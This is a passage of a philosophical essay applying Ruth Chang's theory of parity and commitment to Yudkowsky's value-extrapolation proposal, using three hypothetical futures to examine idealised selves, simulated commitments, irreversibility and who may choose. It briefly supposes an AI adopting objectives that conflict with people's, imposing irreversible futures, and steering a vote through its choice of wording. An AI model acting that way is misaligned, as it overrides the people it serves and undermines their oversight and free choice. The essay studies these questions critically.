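F3 scores lowest at every weighting between 40 and 60 per cent, so the extrapolator can rule it out. F1 and F2 are on a par, because F1 scores higher at some permissible weightings and F2 at others.

If the programmers had fixed the weight on discovery at 50 per cent, the machine would score F1 and F2 equally. Raising F1's score for discovery from 9 to 9.1 would then bring its total to 7.05, and the machine would choose it, so a trivial improvement would decide what kind of society everyone lived in. Yet the improved F1 is still on a par with F2, which scores 7.4 against 6.64 when discovery counts for 40 per cent.

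The result also depends on how wide the range is. If every weight from 0 to 100 per cent were permissible, F3 would no longer be worse than F1 or F2. It scores higher than F1 when discovery counts for less than 25 per cent, and higher than F2 when discovery counts for more than 75 per cent. But no weighting ranks F3 first, because the higher of the other two scores is always at least 7.

So a rule that permits any future unless another is better would permit F3, while a rule that permits only futures ranked first by at least one permissible weighting would not. The stricter rule seems right here. The scores of F1 and F2 always add up to 14, so a fair coin toss between them has an expected score of 7 on every weighting, while F3 always scores 6. Someone might still favour F3 as a compromise that gives everyone a moderate amount of both goods, but if compromise is valuable in itself, it should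 have been one of the criteria.

The extrapolator therefore needs to know which weightings are permissible, as well as which one people would end up using. If further reflection narrowed the range to between 55 and 60 per cent, F1 would be better. Yudkowsky asks what idealised people would want, but the answer may not identify the range. People who all gave discovery 55 per cent might think everyone ought to, or they might think 45 per cent would have been just as reasonable.

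### Which idealised self?

The example assumes that idealised people agree about the range, but there may be many ways to idealise even one person, with different results. Carlsmith's best guess about the nature of value had been something like "idealizing subjectivism", the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that we can rely on an idealised self to tell us what to value.

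*On the limits of idealized values* raises three problems, which it calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. All three bear on an extrapolator:

- We have to use some of our values to decide which changes to a person count as improvements, although the improved person was supposed to tell us what to value.
- Different procedures may produce different idealised selves, with nothing to determine which of them has authority.
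- The view encourages us to wait to find out what we value, when our values may partly be up to us.

Carlsmith concludes that we can't forever try to approximate an ideal self and have to create ourselves, often in the here and now. This closely resembles Chang's view but doesn't depend on parity. Suppose that one idealised version of you reads the lives of great explorers first and gives discovery 55 per cent, while another spends a year with her neighbours first and gives it 45 per cent. Each ranks F1 and F2 without hesitation, but they disagree, so the extrapolator still has no single answer.

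To conclude that F1 and F2 are on a par, we must also assume that both versions weigh the goods permissibly under the same covering value. Otherwise, one version may have made a mistake, or the two may be answering different questions.

Philosophers raised related problems for individuals before anyone proposed this use of AI. Some theories of well-being hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for you. David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this adviser would have to know what many different lives are like from the inside. Someone who remembers life in a modern city can't experience a sheltered religious life the way someone who has known nothing else does. If the adviser forgets each life before trying the next, she may value things differently in each, and it is unclear which judgements we should trust.

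Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that the adviser would need capacities and traits very different from yours to appreciate all these lives. If so, it is hard to see why the adviser's preferences should settle what is good for you.

Both articles give reason to doubt that an adviser could compare F1 and F2 from a neutral position, though neither is about parity or AI. Someone who grew up in F1 might find F2 stifling, and someone from F2 might find F1 lonely. The articles' objections also apply where one option is clearly better, so they are a broader problem for extrapolation than parity is.

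Yudkowsky has a partial reply to Rosati. He calls an extrapolation "distant" when the result would be hard to explain to the actual person, and he gives distant selves less power to recommend than to forbid. If our far more advanced descendants would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should stop us from destroying all of it. This keeps the adviser closer to the person she advises. But a less idealised adviser also knows less, so adjusting the distance isn't enough to secure both authority and full information.

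He also accepts that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. This doesn't trouble him as long as they are all good places to live. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid catastrophe, but it gives up much of the hope that extrapolation would reveal the right future.

The choice that remains could also be very important, because F1 and F2 would give people quite different lives. There may be more than two candidates, too. A fourth future that scored 7.2 for both discovery and community would come first whenever discovery carried between 45 and 55 per cent of the weight. The extrapolator could discard F3 and everything worse and still leave unsettled most of what people would want to argue about.

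### What could the extrapolator do?

The extrapolator could report that F1 and F2 are both acceptable and do nothing more. The report would be accurate, but the society would keep changing while the extrapolator waited, and F2 might come about by default if F1 needed early investment. Yudkowsky suspects that people would want the AI to apply "emergency first aid" to civilisation without deciding their futures for them. That approach would suit this case if the AI could keep both futures available without sacrificing much.

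It could also toss a coin. Arbital recommends something similar when you can bring only one kind of juice to two people and no kind suits them both. You look for a juice that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide which of them gets the juice she likes. This is a fair way to settle a conflict between two people, each of whom may know which juice she prefers, but it doesn't show how to treat options that are on a par for a single person.

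Chang would object to the coin because the futures are on a par. Wang worries instead that randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. He admits that most philosophers doubt that an AI could be accountable. In this case, the people who let a coin decide the future of their society would surely still be accountable for it.

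A third possibility is for the AI to resolve the choice itself. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as forming a preference where the agent had none, through deliberation that changes the agent. If Sartre's student thinks hard and decides to join the Free French, he remakes himself in a way that tossing a coin would not. According to Wang, no known technology lets an AI change its objectives as people change their desires. Some systems modify their own reward models, but by methods that humans designed for human purposes. He calls this the "Resolution Problem" and separates it from the problem of identifying hard choices.

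Wang bases this on what experts say about current systems and doesn't claim to have proved that AI could never do it. He is more interested in whether we should want it to. An AI that could change its own objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. Some trade-offs may also be ones that people should make, even if a machine could make them. But for some decisions, asking people may be too slow and picking arbitrarily may be inappropriate. Wang raises these considerations without reaching a verdict.

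The case against breaking the deadlock by forming a new preference seems stronger for a value extrapolator than for AI in general, because its whole purpose is to act on what people value. If it came to care more about discovery, and chose on that basis, it would be adding a value of its own where people's values don't settle the choice. So its failure to resolve the choice would not be a defect.

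### Can a prediction replace a commitment?

The extrapolator might instead predict what people would commit to and act on that, but Chang argues that this can't work. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a talk in Oxford in February 2025 in which Chang used the example of choosing a partner. If you commit to Harry, you make him the best person for you to spend your life with, but if you drift into living with him, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. A machine can predict that you would commit to Harry, but unless you actually do, Chang said, its values and yours will become misaligned.

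In her interview with Cherwell, she likewise said that machines can't exercise this power for us, however sophisticated they are. For the three futures, her reasoning would go like this:

1. F1 and F2 are on a par for a person who hasn't committed to either.
2. Only her own act of will can give her the will-based reason that would favour one of them.
3. A prediction that she would commit is not an act of her will.
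4. So the prediction doesn't give her the reason, and F1 and F2 are still on a par for her.

The third step is hard to dispute. A registrar may be certain that a couple will marry next year, but she can't record them as married today. The second step is more doubtful because it relies on Chang's theory that commitments create reasons. Someone who follows Raz can reject that theory and still agree that predicting a choice is different from making one.

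If the argument is sound, an extrapolator can't make F1 better for people by predicting that they would commit to it. But the argument doesn't show that acting on the prediction would be wrong, since F1 is not worse than F2. The machine makes a mistake only if it also records F1 as better. It might then reject an improved F2 that people would have been free to prefer, or infer from that record that discovery should count for more in other decisions. This is a form of misalignment, but the designers could prevent it by keeping the machine's predictions separate from its account of people's values.

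Predicting someone's commitments can also give other people reasons to act. If your friend thinks you would probably commit to tennis, she has a good reason to book a court for your birthday, even if her prediction gives you no reason to commit to it. An extrapolator might similarly favour the future that people would be more likely to commit to. It would have to be careful about which commitments it predicted, though, because the same people might commit to discovery if they found themselves in F1 and to community if they found themselves in F2. Those predictions would give it no reason to favour either future.

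Yudkowsky reaches a conclusion close to Chang's by a different argument. He thinks it unlikely that there is a single moral theory for us to discover, so we will have to settle some questions by making decisions. He warns that if people got used to asking their extrapolated selves, they might eventually be told that asking was the only procedure they knew. An extrapolator can predict how we would decide only if we have some way of deciding without consulting it.

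But he doesn't discuss parity or commitments in Chang's sense, and Chang's claim in the talk is about AI in general, not his proposal. Combining his proposal with Chang's claim leads to a conclusion that goes beyond both, that even an AI that could perfectly predict what idealised people would commit to would not have made the choice for them. This conclusion depends on Chang's theory of commitment and on the assumption that some futures would be on a par for idealised people.

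### Could a simulated person commit for you?

A defender of extrapolation might reply that a person inside a good enough simulation would actually make your commitment, so the simulation would do more than predict it. People asked Yudkowsky whether a sufficiently detailed model of someone might become a person. He hoped to avoid creating one by predicting only general features of what people would want. He also recognised that a ban on conscious simulations might prevent the AI from extrapolating some of our decisions, including the one about what counts as a conscious simulation.

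Chang's theory makes the reply harder to defend. If the simulation isn't a person, it has no will, and its output is just another prediction. If it is a person, it can presumably commit to discovery, but its commitment seems to give a reason to the simulated person and not to you. *Hard Choices* says that the effects of a commitment on your reasons "depend entirely on the engagement of your will". For example, your twin sister can't commit to Harry for you, however similar your tastes are.

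Some theories of personal identity might allow that a perfect copy, unlike a twin, is you. Even then, an extrapolator would usually need many copies to find out how often you would commit to each future. If half committed to F1 and half to F2, they could not all have settled what you have most reason to choose. The copies would also be idealised, and the more they differed from you, the less plausible it would be that their wills were yours.

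You might instead commit in advance to whatever your simulated self decided, which would at least be your own act. But in Chang's examples people commit to some feature of an option, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and you would not yet know which features you were committing to. Perhaps "being what I would choose on reflection" is itself a feature you could commit to. If so, some people could give the extrapolator the reason it was missing, but they would have to do so themselves before it acted.

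In the works discussed above, neither Chang nor Yudkowsky asks whether a simulated commitment would count for the original person. These answers come from applying Chang's account of the will to Yudkowsky's worry about simulations, and a different account of personal identity might change them.

### When people commit to different futures

The problem becomes harder with more than one person. Suppose 60 per cent of a society commits to discovery and 40 per cent to community. On Chang's theory, many people in the first group now have most reason to favour F1, and many in the second to favour F2. Before these commitments, the futures were on a par for each of them. Now the two groups have an ordinary disagreement, and the theory doesn't determine whose will-based reasons should prevail.

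Yudkowsky's method for combining what different people want takes account of how strong and how settled their wishes are. Arbital adds that a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it if most other people gain little from it. The method works best when some people care much more than others, so it gives little guidance about F1 and F2 if both groups are wholehearted. A commitment also isn't the same as a strong wish, since someone can quietly commit to something she had never particularly wanted.

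A society might be able to commit as a group, but what this would involve is unclear, since commitments in Chang's sense are private. Parliaments and electorates act publicly, and their decisions look more like promises or laws, which provide given reasons rather than will-based ones.

It would be better to avoid making a single choice for everyone where possible. People can eat different pizzas, and perhaps some could live in a society like F1 and others in one like F2. That works only if the two societies can exist side by side. If the discoveries in F1 required everyone to contribute, or if F2's communities would fall apart once half the population left, one group could have the future it wanted only if the other group didn't.

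### Choices that cannot be undone

Unlike a person's commitment to philosophy, a machine's reshaping of a society may be irreversible. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for decisions that transform a person, can't be revoked and leave her thinking about the life she didn't choose. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies her account to AI. A system may be able to predict someone's chances of getting a job or recovering from an illness, but according to Ji, such estimates can't settle what it will mean to become the person who lives that future, because the experience may change what she values.

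Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with being converted and with drifting. Ji uses "drifting" for entering a future through inertia or circumstance, which is broader than Chang's sense, in which a drifter chooses intentionally. Ji points out that these distinctions concern how someone enters a future, not how good it turns out to be. Someone may drift into a satisfying life or opt for a painful one. Similarly, if an extrapolator imposes F1, the people in it may be perfectly happy even though they did not choose it.

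Irreversibility doesn't affect whether F1 and F2 are on a par, unless being able to change course is one of the things we are comparing. If it is, and it has no drawbacks, a reversible version of F1 is better than an irreversible one. But the reversible version of F1 may still be on a par with an irreversible F2, just as the cheaper near flat was on a par with the large one. So parity alone doesn't support a rule that the AI must always take the reversible option.

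Chang's theory provides a better argument for reversibility. Because commitments can lapse, people may stop being committed to discovery after the AI has made F1 permanent. They would then have no more reason to live in F1 than in F2, and no way to change. Their children, who never committed to anything, would be in that position from the start. The AI would have taken away a choice that their own values left open, even though this doesn't make F1 worse than F2 for them. The ability to switch also has drawbacks, since a society that kept moving between the two could end up worse off than if it had stayed in either.

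Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid irreversible steps, for reasons unrelated to parity. This is partly why his proposal starts from humanity's combined volition rather than granting each person's wishes. Humanity could later decide collectively to let individuals go their own way. If the AI started with individuals, he thought, nobody could change the rules for how they affect one another, and any mistake the programmers had made in those rules would be permanent.

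### Who may make the remaining choice?

Programmers have no special claim to choose between F1 and F2. Yudkowsky insists that they deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but he admits that they can't avoid influencing the result. He writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." In the three-futures example, a programmer who fixed the weight at 51 per cent would have chosen F1 for everyone, perhaps without realising it.

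Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. The rationale is that a veto gives someone much less control than the power to choose the outcome, which is true when there are countless possible outcomes. But if the extrapolator has narrowed them to F1 and F2, a judge who rejects F1 and waits for the next proposal has chosen F2. Yudkowsky would let the programmers make about three attempts at a design, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing between two futures takes only one bit. So a veto meant to prevent disasters could also settle a choice on which the judge has no special authority.

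The obvious alternative is to let the people who will live with the result decide. Yudkowsky and Chang would both do this for some decisions, but they disagree about how much the machine should say. Yudkowsky thought that an extrapolator that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would stop them from developing their own philosophies. He expected direct voting to take over gradually as people became wiser. Chang wants machines to tell us when they have found a hard choice. Her approach seems better for F1 and F2, since people can't decide between the two futures if nobody tells them that both are available. Yudkowsky's worry is more convincing if the machine also recommends one.

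Handing the choice back also doesn't guarantee that people really make it. Ji argues that AI systems can give people the appearance of a meaningful choice while shaping which futures seem realistic or desirable. An extrapolator could accurately describe F1 as either a life of discovery or a life among strangers. If it could predict how people would vote after reading each description, its choice of wording would in effect decide the vote. It might have to offer several descriptions, or let supporters of each future write their own.

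A vote would not make F1 better than F2, and it would not give the losing side a will-based reason to support the result. But it would help with the difficulty Boot raised about the minister who can't tell people why she chose the policy that was worse for them. If most people voted for F1, those who wanted F2 could at least be told that they had the same say as everyone else, and nobody would have to pretend that F2 was worse.
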